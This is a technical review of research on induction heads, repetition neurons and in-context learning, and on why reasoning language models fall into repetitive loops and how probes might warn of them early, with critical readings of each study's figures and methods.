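A few-shot prompt repeats the same format with new content in each example, and the model has to continue the series. Yan and colleagues attribute in-context learning partly to the reinforcement that makes text more probable each time it repeats, and Olsson and colleagues suggested that induction heads can complete looser patterns as well as exact copies. If they are right, an edit that stops loops could also stop a model from learning from its prompt.

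### Few-shot tasks without induction heads

In *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*, Crosbie and Shutova (2024) tested this on Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. They scored every attention head by prefix matching on repeated random tokens. Then they replaced the outputs of the top 1 or 3 percent of heads (about 10 or 31 of Llama's 1,024) with those heads' average outputs on ordinary text. For comparison, they did the same to random heads from the same layers.

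Their main tasks ask the model to label short sequences. In the Repetition task, a sequence like XHXH is "Foo" and four random letters are "Bar". Recursion uses sequences like VDDD, and centre-embedding uses mirrored ones like XBVBX. Two other tasks use word pairs. For example, a fruit followed by an animal might be "Foo" and a piece of furniture followed by a profession "Bar". Since the labels mean nothing, the model can learn the rule only from the examples, and its accuracy without them is about 50 percent.

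The table gives accuracy in percent with ten examples in the prompt.

| Model and task | No ablation | 1% induction heads | 1% random heads | 3% induction heads | 3% random heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, Repetition | 91.3 | 59.7 | 85.9 | 51.5 | 79.7 |
| Llama-3-8B, Recursion | 91.5 | 67.9 | 86.5 | 52.9 | 84.6 |
| Llama-3-8B, fruit and animal pairs | 99.4 | 96.2 | 99.3 | 69.4 | 98.3 |
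| InternLM2-20B, Repetition | 88.1 | 73.4 | 86.9 | 72.5 | 84.1 |

Removing 31 heads left Llama guessing on the letter tasks. The word pairs held up better, at least after the smaller ablation.

Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary language tasks and measured how much ten examples improve accuracy over none. In Llama-3-8B, removing 1 percent of heads cut this benefit by 63.8 percent on a task that separates subjective from objective sentences, compared with 11.8 percent for random heads. On sentiment analysis, the benefit fell by 113 percent, so the model did slightly worse with examples than without them.

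In a final test, Crosbie and Shutova left the heads in place and blocked only their attention to tokens that had followed similar tokens earlier in the prompt. Llama's accuracy on the Repetition task fell to 65.3 percent with 1 percent of heads blocked, nearly as low as when those heads were removed. They conclude that the heads help by matching and copying. However, the blocked tokens include the examples' labels, so the block would also disable a head that uses the labels for some other purpose.

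### Removing repetition neurons at three depths

A model has hundreds of times more neurons than attention heads, so removing neurons might allow a more selective edit. Doan, Hiraoka and Inui tried this in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning* (2025). They ranked the 458,752 neurons of LLaMA-3.1-8B by how much their activation rises when a loop starts, as Hiraoka and Inui had done. Then they zeroed 250 repetition neurons at a time from the first, middle or last fifth of the layers. They didn't test the layers in between.

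They rebuilt the five labeling tasks from Crosbie and Shutova's study. One Repetition prompt tells the model to classify sequences by following ten labeled examples. Six repeat a pair of letters, such as "N Y N Y", and are labeled Foo. The other four, such as "N M Y C", are labeled Bar. The prompt ends with "U Z U Z:", and the right answer is Foo.

Doan and colleagues measured recall separately for sequences with and without the pattern. For sequences with the pattern, recall is the share that the model labels Foo. The table shows how much this share changed with ten examples in the prompt, where −0.50 means a drop of 50 percentage points.

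| Task | 250 early neurons | 250 middle neurons | 250 late neurons | 3% of induction heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | −0.01 | −0.04 | −0.43 | −0.77 |
| Recursion | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.56 | −0.77 |
| Centre-embedding | +0.01 | −0.07 | −0.68 | −0.75 |
| Word pairs 1 | −0.01 | −0.02 | −0.38 | −0.53 |
| Word pairs 2 | −0.02 | −0.05 | −0.59 | −0.63 |

The late neurons make up about 0.05 percent of the model's neurons, but removing them did almost as much damage on some tasks as removing 31 heads. (Doan and colleagues' discussion attributes the losses in the last column to removing three heads, but their tables give the same numbers for removing 3 percent of heads.) Removing the late neurons and the heads together reduced recall on pattern items by more than 90 percent on three of the five tasks, and by up to 96 percent. Removing equal numbers of random neurons and random heads had almost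 no effect on these items.

### Lost recognition, or a preference for "Bar"?

Recall on pattern items alone exaggerates the damage. A model that always answered Bar would have a recall of 0 percent on pattern items and 100 percent on the others, so its accuracy would be 50 percent. A recall loss of 90 points or more can therefore mean an accuracy loss of less than 50 points.

Removing heads did shift the model's answers in this way. The two kinds of item are equally common, so the change in accuracy is the average of the two changes in recall. The table shows these changes, in percentage points, for the letter tasks with ten examples.

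| Task | Heads removed | Pattern items | Other items | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 1% | −2.5 | −44.4 | −23 |
| | 3% | −76.7 | +14.5 | −31 |
| Recursion | 1% | +0.1 | −46.5 | −23 |
| | 3% | −77.1 | +18.7 | −29 |
| Centre-embedding | 1% | +5.2 | −38.1 | −16 |
| | 3% | −75.4 | +37.9 | −19 |

Removing 1 percent of the heads eliminated most of the accuracy, and removing 3 percent mainly changed which items the model got wrong. Doan and colleagues, however, describe the losses at 1 percent as modest and write that pattern recognition collapses at 3 percent.

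Removing the late neurons also tended to raise recall on items without a pattern. Doan and colleagues attribute this to the model becoming less biased toward detecting repetition. The model might equally have become biased toward the word "Bar", since "Foo" always marks the pattern in their prompts. Swapping the two labels in half of the prompts would distinguish these explanations. If the late neurons help recognize patterns, removing them should lower recall on pattern items with either label.

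Some of the wrong answers may not be labels. *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads mainly help a model recognize which labels are possible, and help much less with picking the correct one. When the labels are invented, the model can learn the possible answers only from the examples. Doan and colleagues counted whatever token came next as the answer, and saw broken outputs after removing heads. Crosbie and Shutova avoided this problem by comparing only the probabilities of the permitted labels. Accuracy still fell to near chance, so a failure to produce a label can't explain the whole loss.

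### The case for removing only middle-layer neurons

Doan and colleagues measured the benefit on 100 looping texts by removing repetition neurons or attention heads starting where each loop began. Removing late repetition neurons cut the number of loops by up to 40 percent. Removing 3 percent of the induction heads also cut it sharply, but removing more brought some repetition back. Removing random heads also reduced loops somewhat.

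Removing middle-layer neurons also reduced loops, and it lowered recall on pattern items by at most 7 points. Doan and colleagues therefore propose removing only these neurons. They call the reduction in loops substantial, but they show it only as a curve and don't state its size in the text. That number is needed to judge the proposal, because the edit would be well worth the lost recall if it stopped 30 percent of loops but hardly worth making if it stopped 5 percent.

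The comparison also uses equal numbers of middle and late neurons, but the late layers contain more of the neurons whose activation rises most, so removing the 250 late neurons may be a stronger intervention. Doan and colleagues could have removed additional middle neurons until loops fell by the same 40 percent, then compared recall. If recall stayed intact, that would show that depth matters. If it dropped as far as it did with the late neurons, removing middle neurons would have seemed less harmful to recall only because the original intervention was weaker.

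### Sentiment and translation

Doan and colleagues then tested the proposal on 1,000 movie reviews. They measured F1, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1. Each cell lists the F1 scores before ablation, after removing 250 middle neurons, and after removing 250 late ones.

| Model | No examples | Five examples |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.1-8B | 0.891 / 0.890 / 0.894 | 0.889 / 0.896 / 0.857 |
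| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.948 / 0.952 / 0.933 | 0.935 / 0.937 / 0.932 |
| LLaMA-2-13B | 0.810 / 0.831 / 0.839 | 0.942 / 0.938 / 0.937 |

With examples in the prompt, only LLaMA-3.1-8B scored noticeably lower after ablation. But even before ablation, it did no better with five examples than with none, so this task is a weak test of its ability to learn from them. LLaMA-2-13B is a better test because examples raised its score by 0.13. Removing its late repetition neurons lowered its five-example score by only 0.005. So at least in this case, a model can lose these neurons and still benefit from examples.

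On translation into English, removing the middle neurons of LLaMA-3.1-8B changed BLEU by less than 1 point. The late neurons mattered far more:

| Source language | BLEU change, no examples | BLEU change, five examples |
|---|---|---|
| Czech | −12.0 | −4.0 |
| German | −6.7 | −3.6 |
| Chinese | −5.8 | −8.2 |

These losses can't come only from damage to in-context learning, because they also occur when the prompt has no examples. For Czech and German, they are even larger without examples. The late neurons evidently contribute to this model's output more generally, and losing that contribution may explain part of the damage on the labeling tasks too.

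The other two models don't show the same loss. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing late-layer neurons with no examples in the prompt raised BLEU by 0.7 to 2.9 points, and in LLaMA-2-13B no language lost as much as 1 point. Doan and colleagues write that BERTScore, which compares a translation's meaning with that of a reference, fell in 17 of 18 late-layer experiments and 3 of 18 middle-layer ones, but their tables show falls in 11 and 6. Removing middle-layer neurons still looks safer, but by a much smaller margin.

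They also write that removing middle neurons reduced repetition in the translations. The only measure of variety in the tables is distinct-2, the number of different two-word sequences divided by the total number. For LLaMA-3.1-8B, it fell slightly in all six middle-layer experiments, so by this measure the translations became a little more repetitive. It fell by up to 0.07 when the late neurons were removed. Distinct-2 therefore doesn't support the claim, though it is an imperfect measure of looping because it also falls when texts get longer.

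### Do the heads switch on the neurons?

Hiraoka and Inui suggested that middle-layer neurons detect repetition and last-layer neurons reproduce it. Doan and colleagues treat this "two-peak" account inconsistently. They write that their ablation results contradict it, because pattern recognition depended on the late neurons, but in their conclusion they describe the same experiments as revealing middle-layer detectors and late-layer replicators.

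The results fit Doan and colleagues' earlier statement better. If the middle neurons were the model's main pattern detectors, removing them should have made patterns much harder to recognize. Doan and colleagues also consider that other components may do the same job. In that case the middle neurons may still detect patterns, but the experiment gives no positive evidence that they do.

Doan and colleagues also propose a cascade in which induction heads find the pattern and then activate repetition neurons, which enforce the repeated output. They infer this from the combined ablation, which did more damage than removing either group alone. But in a strict cascade, where the heads act only through these neurons, removing both groups would do no more damage than removing the neurons alone.

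The late neurons and the heads could produce nearly the same result if they worked independently. Suppose the model gets almost every pattern item right before the ablation. On the Recursion task, it then gets about 44 percent right without the late neurons and about 23 percent right without the heads. If the two effects are independent, removing both leaves 0.44 × 0.23, or about 10 percent, which is a loss of 90 percent. The same calculation gives a loss of 92 percent for centre-embedding. Doan and colleagues observed similar losses, so the combined ablation can't show that one group drives the other.

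A partial cascade is still possible, because the heads may also act through neurons outside the chosen 250. Doan and colleagues acknowledge that they inferred what the neurons do only from changes in performance, and that someone would need to trace the activations.

### In-context learning with the induction heads removed

The labeling tasks may be unusually sensitive to these edits. Three of the five require the model to detect a repeated letter, so a model that can't detect repeats will fail them however well it learns other things from examples. The word-pair tasks don't require repeated words, but the model still has to detect a recurring pattern.

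Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, used a broader set of tasks and reached a different conclusion from Crosbie and Shutova. They compared induction heads with function-vector heads, whose outputs carry a compact representation of the task that the examples demonstrate. To find them, they shuffled the answers in a prompt so that the examples no longer taught the task. They then replaced one head's output with its average output on correct prompts:

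score = p(correct answer, with the head's output replaced) − p(correct answer, shuffled prompt).

If the replacement raises the probability from 0.10 to 0.25, the head scores 0.15.

In seven of the 12 models studied, the top 2 percent of heads by induction score and the top 2 percent by function-vector score did not overlap. But the two scores are correlated. A typical function-vector head ranks around the 90th to 95th percentile for induction, so an experiment that removes many induction heads will also remove some of the function-vector heads that represent the task.

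Yin and Steinhardt tested induction heads and function-vector heads separately by removing each type while sparing the top heads of the other. In models with more than 1 billion parameters, removing induction heads reduced accuracy on 19 language tasks about as much as removing random heads did. Removing function-vector heads still caused a large loss. If this holds for Llama-3-8B, much of the damage that Crosbie and Shutova found may come from heads that serve as both types. However, Yin and Steinhardt's tasks don't include the letter sequences, which could still depend on induction heads alone.

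They trace another part of the disagreement to how Olsson and colleagues measured in-context learning. That measure is the model's loss (its prediction error) at the 500th token of a text minus its loss at the 50th, so a lower value is better. A model scores better on it by predicting names and phrases that have already appeared, even if it can't learn a new task from examples. In the larger models, removing induction heads worsened this measure more than removing function-vector heads did.

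Induction heads help retrieve what came after an earlier token. In *Beyond Semantics*, Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) repeated one token among random ones and measured how strongly four transformers predicted the tokens that had followed it. Removing induction heads weakened this recall more than removing random heads in 13 of 16 comparisons. Three models with recurrent or state-space designs showed similar recall, so a model doesn't need a transformer's induction heads to copy from its context.

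The answer also depends on how loosely one defines induction. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) finds that the heads that read the example labels are induction heads, but that they match on an item's class instead of the exact token. Given a new positive review, such a head could attend to the labels of earlier positive reviews that use entirely different words. Yin and Steinhardt selected induction heads using repeated random tokens, a test that might miss these heads. The two results are therefore compatible, since the model could still use the examples by matching on class after the exact-copying heads are removed.

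### Losing exact copying but keeping the task

*The Dual-Route Model of Induction* reports an ablation that separates these abilities. The prompts list ten words, then begin a second list of their translations, synonyms, antonyms or exact copies. When the researchers removed the top token-copying heads of Llama-2-7B, the model could no longer copy lists of nonsense tokens. It could still translate, give synonyms and copy English words, apparently by using heads that copy meaning.

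With 32 of these heads removed, the model paraphrased sentences it was supposed to copy word for word. When given a short Python loop to copy, Llama-3-8B instead wrote a one-line version of the same operation. Such an edit would preserve performance on many few-shot tasks but corrupt quotations, names and code.

Training a model to copy less gives a similar division. Şahin and colleagues compared their HAPAX model, whose training ignored tokens that an induction head could predict, with an ordinary model on tasks with five examples. The table shows accuracy in percent.

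| Task | Ordinary model | HAPAX |
|---|---|---|
| Pick the first of three words | 94.9 | 19.1 |
| Find the person named in a text | 72.0 | 19.9 |
| Label the sentiment of a text | 64.6 | 17.4 |
| Give the capital of a country | 29.6 | 42.3 |
| Turn a singular noun into a plural | 63.9 | 76.6 |
| Average of 34 tasks whose answers aren't in the input | 20.6 | 19.5 |

HAPAX lost most of its ability to find an answer in the prompt but did better on capitals and plurals. The ordinary model can score well on sentiment by repeating labels it has seen, even though the task doesn't seem to need copying, because the right label usually appears in the examples.

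To remove this advantage, Şahin and colleagues chose examples whose labels were never the right answer. The average then fell to 15.1 percent for the ordinary model and rose to 22.1 percent for HAPAX. These averages overstate how much better HAPAX learns from examples. The sentiment task has only two labels, so every example now has the wrong one, and a model that avoids repeating labels does better for that reason alone. On that task, the ordinary model scored 2.7 percent and HAPAX 36.8 percent. The plural task is more convincing because its answers rarely recur and both models scored the same as before.

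HAPAX also wrote less repetitive text. A language model judged 84 percent of the ordinary model's continuations not fluent. In the printed examples, the ordinary model starts repeating itself early, while HAPAX continues the story. Şahin and colleagues didn't count loops, but the result suggests that a model can repeat itself less and still learn some tasks from examples.

This evidence is limited because the main models are small and fail most of the tasks most of the time, and because HAPAX kept some ability to copy. One of its 128 attention heads still reached a prefix-matching score above 0.8. When Şahin and colleagues tightened the restriction so that training also ignored tokens predictable from similar tokens, average accuracy dropped to 10.9 percent. That version discards more than half of the training signal, so the drop may come from learning less overall.

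A model trained this way can also develop other methods of in-context learning that an ordinary model lacks. Removing just two of the heads that record the preceding token brought the ordinary model's accuracy close to zero. The same kind of ablation did less damage in HAPAX, and Şahin and colleagues suggest that its in-context learning relies on a wider range of components. Suppressing copying in a finished model may therefore harm in-context learning more than training the model to rely less on copying.

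## What happens inside a reasoning model when it loops?

Reasoning models write out long reasoning before they answer, and much of it rechecks earlier steps. A loop can therefore begin with the model repeating an idea in different words, and only later, if at all, repeating whole sentences exactly.

Pipis and colleagues give an example from OpenThinker3-1.5B, a small open reasoning model. The model had to count the eight-digit numbers that use each of the digits 1 to 8 once and are divisible by 22. It correctly worked out that the digits in the odd positions add up to 18, then made a mistake about the last digit and reached a contradiction. It started over, got 18 again, made the same mistake and reached the same contradiction. After about five more rounds, it made a different mistake and moved on. A detector that looks for exact copies could miss this loop.

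Reasoning can also lead to loops that a direct answer avoids. When Lazaridis and colleagues asked Gemma 4 31B to list the episodes of *The Wire*, it looped in five of eight runs with reasoning on and in none with reasoning off. But the two smallest Gemma 4 models looped about equally often in both modes across all the prompts used to develop the edits.

### How often reasoning models loop

*Circular Reasoning*, published in January 2026, distinguishes two kinds of loop. In a numerical loop, a group of digits l tokens long repeats k times in a row, with k × l > 500, so a three-token group counts once it has appeared 167 times. In a statement loop, one or more whole sentences repeat.

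To measure both, the researchers built LoopBench, a set of 700 problems, 100 for each of seven tasks. Three tasks require long arithmetic, such as computing a square root to hundreds of decimal places. The other four require the model to track many dependent steps, as in the Tower of Hanoi or puzzles about who is lying. GPT-5 wrote the problems. The instructions required each model to show every step.

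The table gives the percentage of responses that looped for some of the models. The open models ran at a temperature of 0.6 with a mild decoding penalty, and the closed ones ran at their default settings.

| Model | Type | Numerical | Statement | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Reasoning | 17.1 | 44.9 | 62.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | Reasoning | 14.0 | 36.0 | 50.0 |
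| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning | 18.9 | 10.4 | 29.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning | 26.4 | 4.3 | 30.7 |
| Qwen3-8B-base | Base | 20.6 | 1.7 | 22.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Instruction-tuned | 24.8 | 0.6 | 25.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1, thinking on | Reasoning, closed | 4.4 | 0.3 | 4.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, thinking on | Reasoning, closed | 5.0 | 0.3 | 5.3 |

Numerical loops occur in every type of model. Statement loops are rare in base and instruction-tuned models and common in many open reasoning models. The highest rates are all in models that DeepSeek made by distillation, which here means training smaller models on text written by its large model R1. Four of the five distilled models tested had statement loops in 25 to 45 percent of responses. Qwen3-32B also reasons at length but had them in 4.3 percent, not far above the 2.9 percent for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, so reasoning at length doesn't by itself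 make statement loops common.

The two kinds of loop also respond differently to randomness. When researchers raised the distilled 7B model's temperature from 0.1 to 1.0 and let it choose among more candidate tokens, statement loops fell from 61.4 to 3.9 percent, but numerical loops fell only from 30.6 to 14.9 percent. Sampling a different word after "But" can change the direction of an argument, whereas a long run of zeros has few points where the output can diverge.

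LoopBench is meant to provoke loops, so models loop on it much more often than on ordinary hard problems. At the same settings as in the table, the distilled 7B model looped on 2 of 30 competition problems from AIME 2025 and on 7.5 percent of a sample of graduate-level questions.

### Some of the problems have no answer

*Circular Reasoning* prints one example problem for each of its seven tasks, and at least two of these problems have no solution. One is to find a path through a four-dimensional grid from (0, 0, 0, 0) to (9, 9, 9, 9), where each move changes one coordinate by 1. The path must avoid every point whose coordinates add up to a multiple of 3, apart from the start and the goal. Each move changes the sum by 1, so any path from the start, where the sum is 0, to the goal, where it is 36, must pass through a point with a sum of 3, which is forbidden.

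In the other puzzle, sixteen logicians stand in a 4 × 4 grid, each with a hidden number. Each can see the other numbers in their row, and the host announces that every row adds up to 50. Anyone can work out their own number at once by subtraction, yet the premise is that all of them fail to do so for 35 rounds.

In a third example, the correct answer looks like a loop. The task is to compute the square root of 99,980,001 to 700 decimal places. The root is exactly 9,999, so a complete answer ends in 700 zeros. If a model treats each digit as a token, this answer meets the definition of a numerical loop above, although the repetition is benign.

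If the printed examples are typical, many loops on LoopBench may be responses to impossible tasks. Comparing the models is still useful because they all faced the same problems, but the comparison may partly measure how readily a model gives up on impossible tasks. In one looping response, Qwen3-8B wrote that there seemed to be no solution, "but the problem says there is one", and concluded that it must have made a mistake.

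### Newer models

The LoopBench figures date from January 2026 and the closed models in the table came out in 2025, so the figures are a poor guide to the same companies' current models. Evidence on newer models comes mostly from small open ones, and it shows that the problem has continued. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) says that on a notable share of prompts, the reasoning versions of Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.5-4B were still reasoning when the evaluators cut them off at 32,000 tokens. Larger models in the same families stopped much more reliably. The report suggests, only as a guess, that the smallest models had too little reinforcement learning on their own output.

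*Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) found loops in Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning, though a model can also fail to finish without looping. The longest reasoning contained the most repeated four-token sequences, and many of the responses the researchers read were loops. The model did worst on the tasks where it repeated itself most, so the extra length didn't help. A long context doesn't make loops inevitable, since a second model trained with the same 32,000-token context kept its reasoning short on easy tasks and wrote more on hard mathematics.

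### What changes inside the model

*Circular Reasoning* studies loops mainly in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B and Qwen3-8B. When exact repetition starts, the probability of the top token jumps and entropy falls almost to zero. Mahaut and Franzon saw entropy fall in ordinary text too, so the drop isn't specific to reasoning.

The hidden states (the residual stream vectors at each layer) also become more alike from cycle to cycle. The researchers compared the vectors at a paragraph-opening "But" in consecutive cycles. As the loop went on, their cosine similarity approached 1 and the distance between them shrank toward zero, which the researchers call a state collapse. A transformer computes these vectors from the text, so we should expect them to be nearly equal if the preceding few hundred tokens are the same in both cycles. The same would probably happen if a user asked the model to repeat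 a paragraph ten times. The convergence therefore describes a loop well but doesn't explain why it continues.

A third sign appears before any exact repetition. The researchers averaged the last layer's vectors over each sentence, then sorted the sentences of a response into 200 clusters. One cluster contained "Wait, let me think differently" and "Wait, maybe I misread the problem." Suppose the clusters of successive sentences run

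12, 87, 41, 90, 54, 41, 90, 54, 41, 90, 54.

From the third sentence on, the response cycles through three kinds of thought, even if no two sentences are worded the same way. In the plotted examples, such cycles began well before the text itself repeated. The researchers conclude that the model gets stuck repeating the same ideas before it repeats the same text.

This fits the divisibility example, but the analysis needs a control because the researchers built these graphs only for responses that ended in a loop. Successful reasoning also includes many sentences beginning with "Wait" and checks of several cases in the same order, so its clusters may cycle too. Counting how often clusters cycle in responses that reach an answer would show whether cycling is a warning sign of looping or a normal part of careful reasoning.

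### "But", "Wait" and the pull of recent text

The researchers propose that statement loops start when the model reaches an impasse and keeps trying again. To look for a trigger, they compared 50 looping responses with 50 others. Just before a loop, words such as "But", "Wait" and "Maybe" became unusually frequent and received an unusually large share of the model's attention. The model is typically uncertain how to continue at these words, and the researchers conclude that attention to them drives the loop.

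The two measurements aren't independent. If "Wait" makes up 5 percent of the earlier tokens and attention is even, it gets 5 percent of the attention. If its frequency doubles, so does its share, without any change in how the model treats the word. Attention per occurrence would be a better measure. Even if that rose, both the words and the attention could be results of the impasse. To test whether attention to these words causes loops, researchers could reduce it just before a loop and count how many loops still follow.

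The researchers attribute a loop's persistence to a "V-shaped" attention pattern. The model attends mostly to the first tokens of the text, which act as attention sinks, and to the last 128 tokens. When the recent text is repetitive, most of the attention that doesn't go to the sinks goes to repeated text, which makes further repetition more likely.

The V shape also appears in normal writing. In a loop, the pattern stays the same while the recent text it covers becomes repetitive, so this account doesn't require a separate looping mechanism. The account works best for short cycles. If a statement loop repeats every 300 tokens, the last 128 tokens contain less than half a cycle, and the model must look further back to find what came next in the previous cycle. Induction heads could do this, but the researchers report attention by region of the text, so we can't tell which heads were responsible.

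Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Goes Astray*, tested whether changing attention affects looping. They used prompts designed to make models loop, so their loop rates don't apply to normal use. One of their measures compares how a model spreads its attention over words that occur both in the prompt and in its own output:

similarity = 1 − ½ Σ |q_prompt(v) − q_output(v)|,

where q(v) is word v's share of the attention within each part. Suppose the prompt and the output share only the words "train" and "speed". If attention within the prompt is split 0.5 and 0.5 between them, and attention within the output is split 0.9 and 0.1, the similarity is 0.6. In one distilled DeepSeek model, it averaged 0.81 in direct answers and 0.71 in useful reflection, but only 0.39 in verbatim loops and 0.12 in reflection that no longer made progress.

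They also report that attention shifts from the prompt to recent output as a loop develops. This result is hard to interpret because they define the measure as the share of attention on the prompt, but the printed formula adds up attention to the output. In their discussion, they interpret high values sometimes as attention to the prompt and sometimes as attention to the output.

The intervention gives better evidence about what causes looping. When a classifier detected trouble, the program rescaled the attention weights in selected layers toward the values seen in normal responses. The average loop rate in five models fell from 37.0 to 27.2 percent, and accuracy on ordinary questions rose by 4 points. So attention seems to help cause looping, although most loops continued. In Qwen3.6-27B, the newest Qwen model tested, the rate fell only from 28.8 to 26.4 percent. Equally large random changes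 to the attention weights would be a useful control.

### An early warning for statement loops

If the internal signs come before the repeated text, a program could use them to predict a loop. *Circular Reasoning* tries this for statement loops with a method called CUSUM, short for cumulative sum. A linear classifier, trained to tell looping text from normal text, gives each new sentence a score x. The program then updates a running total,

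Sᵢ = max(0, Sᵢ₋₁ + xᵢ − r),

where r is the average score in responses that don't loop. It raises an alarm when the total stays above a threshold for several sentences in a row, usually three to five. Here is an example with invented scores, r = −1, a threshold of 5 and a requirement of three sentences:

| Sentence | Score x | Running total S | Above 5? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −1.2 | 0 | No |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1.5 | No |
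| 3 | 1.0 | 3.5 | No |
| 4 | 1.5 | 6.0 | Yes |
| 5 | 2.0 | 9.0 | Yes |
| 6 | 1.0 | 11.0 | Yes, alarm |

A single odd sentence has little effect, while a series of slightly suspicious ones adds up.

In eight models, the method gave a warning before 64 to 76 percent of statement loops. The average warning came 37 to 51 sentences (about 1,300 to 1,900 tokens) before the text began to repeat. The method also raised false alarms in 24 to 34 percent of responses that never looped. When the alarm was triggered by the first sentence above the threshold, the method caught 72 to 86 percent of loops, but false alarms rose to between 40 and 62 percent.

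These error rates would be a serious problem in practice because most responses don't loop. The distilled 7B model had statement loops on 6 percent of the graduate-level questions. At that rate, 60 of every 1,000 responses would loop. If the method worked as well on these questions as on LoopBench, it would catch about 44 of the 60 and raise about 226 false alarms among the other 940 responses, so about five out of six alarms would be wrong.

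The false-alarm rate is also surprisingly high given how the researchers set the threshold. They report taking the largest total among 50 normal responses for each model and multiplying it by at least 1.2. Even without that extra margin, a new response of the same kind would exceed the largest of 50 only about 2 percent of the time. Either the normal responses in the test were quite different from those used for calibration, or the procedure differed from the description.

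The warning's lead time is measured to the point where the words begin to repeat, but the researchers say the model may already be cycling through the same ideas by then. A warning 40 sentences earlier could therefore be detecting a loop of ideas that is already under way. It would still save computation, but it wouldn't show that a loop can be detected from the model's state before the reasoning goes wrong.

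### Why a 99 percent accurate probe shows little

These alarms come from a probe, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations. It tells looping from normal states with at least 99 percent accuracy. A program that searched for repeated sentences would also do very well, so the useful test is whether a probe works on text that hasn't started to repeat.

*Detection Is Not Early Warning* (De Negri, Sartori and colleagues, 2026) studies loops in three instruction-tuned models with 7 or 8 billion parameters and shows that the usual measures of loop detection can be misleading. One common measure is AUROC, the probability that a detector scores a random looping response higher than a random normal one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect detector. A rule that only checks whether a response has reached the length limit has an AUROC of almost 1, because every looping response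 runs that long, but it can never warn of a loop in advance.

The same problem affects real probes. In Apertus-8B, probes at every layer had an AUROC above 0.96, but the probe at the best layer flagged seven times as many of the last 256 tokens before the loop as the probe at the worst layer. When De Negri and colleagues kept only the highest-scoring token of each response, which usually lies deep inside the loop, AUROC stayed the same but almost every early warning disappeared.

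In their own test, they set each probe's threshold so that at most 5 percent of normal responses in a validation set raised a false alarm, then measured when the first alarm came on new prompts. A language model marked where each loop began, and people checked every marked loop in the test set. In Apertus-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, more than half of the first alarms came before the loop, with the median alarm 137 to 232 tokens ahead. In Mistral-7B, most came after the loop had started. Rules based only on repeated text or on the model's confidence were hardly better than alarms placed at random.

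So some models carry a sign of a coming loop that simple text statistics miss. The start of a loop is also easier to locate in these models than in long reasoning, where the ideas may repeat before the words do. De Negri and colleagues note that *Circular Reasoning* counts only alarms raised before the repetition but tunes its threshold for detection. The next step would be to run the stricter test on reasoning models, with separate labels for where the ideas start to repeat and where the words do.

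*Speculative Probing* (2026) comes closer to the first of these labels. A language model judged whether about 10,000 pieces of reasoning by Qwen3.5-Plus were looping without progress. Probes on three smaller Qwen3.5 models matched its judgments 87 to 91.5 percent of the time. The probes still detect loops only after the fact. The smaller models were also reading another model's text, so the results show that a model can recognize a loop in text it reads, but not whether the internal state of the model that wrote the text contained a warning.

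The start of a model's reasoning has so far been a poor predictor of whether the model will finish. In *Token Budget Saturation*, Oladri, Mohamed and Jawahar (2026) gave the distilled 7B model 200 competition problems under greedy decoding. In the first run, 43.5 percent of responses hadn't finished their reasoning after 10,000 tokens. Only 11.5 percent of these reached the right answer, compared with 96.5 percent of those that finished. In a second run, they used probes on the first 50 to 300 tokens to predict which responses would finish. The best layer had an AUROC of only 0.61.

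Even that figure may be inflated. Whenever a probe scored below 0.5, Oladri and colleagues counted it as the same distance above. If they did this separately for each test group of about 40 problems, a probe with no information would average about 0.58. Difficulty also predicts the outcome better than the probe does. Later problems in these competitions tend to be harder. In the first run, 41 of the 87 unfinished responses were on the last five problems of an exam, compared with 18 of the 113 finished ones. Knowing only whether a problem is among those last five gives an AUROC of about 0.66. The probe might therefore be detecting a weak signal of difficulty. The outcome it predicts is also broader than looping, since a response can run out of tokens without repeating itself.

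Zhang and colleagues report much earlier signals. For questions with a missing premise, their classifier's predicted probability of looping reached 50 percent around token 450, while the repetition began around token 4,450. But most of the looping examples came from different prompt collections than the normal ones, so the classifier could partly be detecting the kind of prompt. One could test this by running the same question many times and checking whether the classifier separates the runs that loop from those that don't. The timing figures also cover only responses that did loop.

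### How imperfect learning could start a loop

Pipis and colleagues (December 2025) instead ask what a model must have learned badly for loops to occur. They gave nine open reasoning models AIME problems and sampled 20 responses per problem at each temperature. The table shows how often three of the models looped under greedy decoding. The first two learned from reasoning written by the third. The figures come from a later version of the paper, which corrected an error in the training of the authors' small models.

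| Model | Role | Looping responses |
|---|---|---|
| OpenThinker3-1.5B | Student | 30% |
| OpenThinker3-7B | Student | 10% |
| QwQ-32B | Teacher | 4% |

A student that had learned its teacher's behavior perfectly would loop no more than the teacher, so the extra loops must come from errors in learning. The argument is sound but broad, because any difference between student and teacher counts as an error. Most models also looped more on harder problems. The smallest student looped 51 percent of the time on the hardest third of the problems and 13 percent of the time on the easiest third.

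They propose two ways in which such errors produce loops. The first is risk aversion. Suppose that at some point in an argument the teacher takes the next real step 70 percent of the time and restates a known fact 30 percent of the time. The right step depends on the problem, and the student can't tell which of n possible steps it is. The best it can do is to match the overall frequencies:

p(restate) = 0.3, and p(each possible step) = 0.7 / n.

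With n = 5, each step gets a probability of 0.14, so restating is the most probable choice even though the teacher usually moved forward. Under greedy decoding, the student restates the fact, which leaves it in much the same position, so it restates the fact again. This happens whenever n is 3 or more.

To test the idea, they trained small transformers from scratch on a path-finding task. A start node leads to a central node, where five paths branch off to different ends, one of which is the goal. The model reads the list of connections and writes a walk to the goal. In the training examples, the walk moves toward the goal with probability 0.7 at each node and jumps back to the start with probability 0.3. Only the central node is difficult, because every other node has a single way forward.

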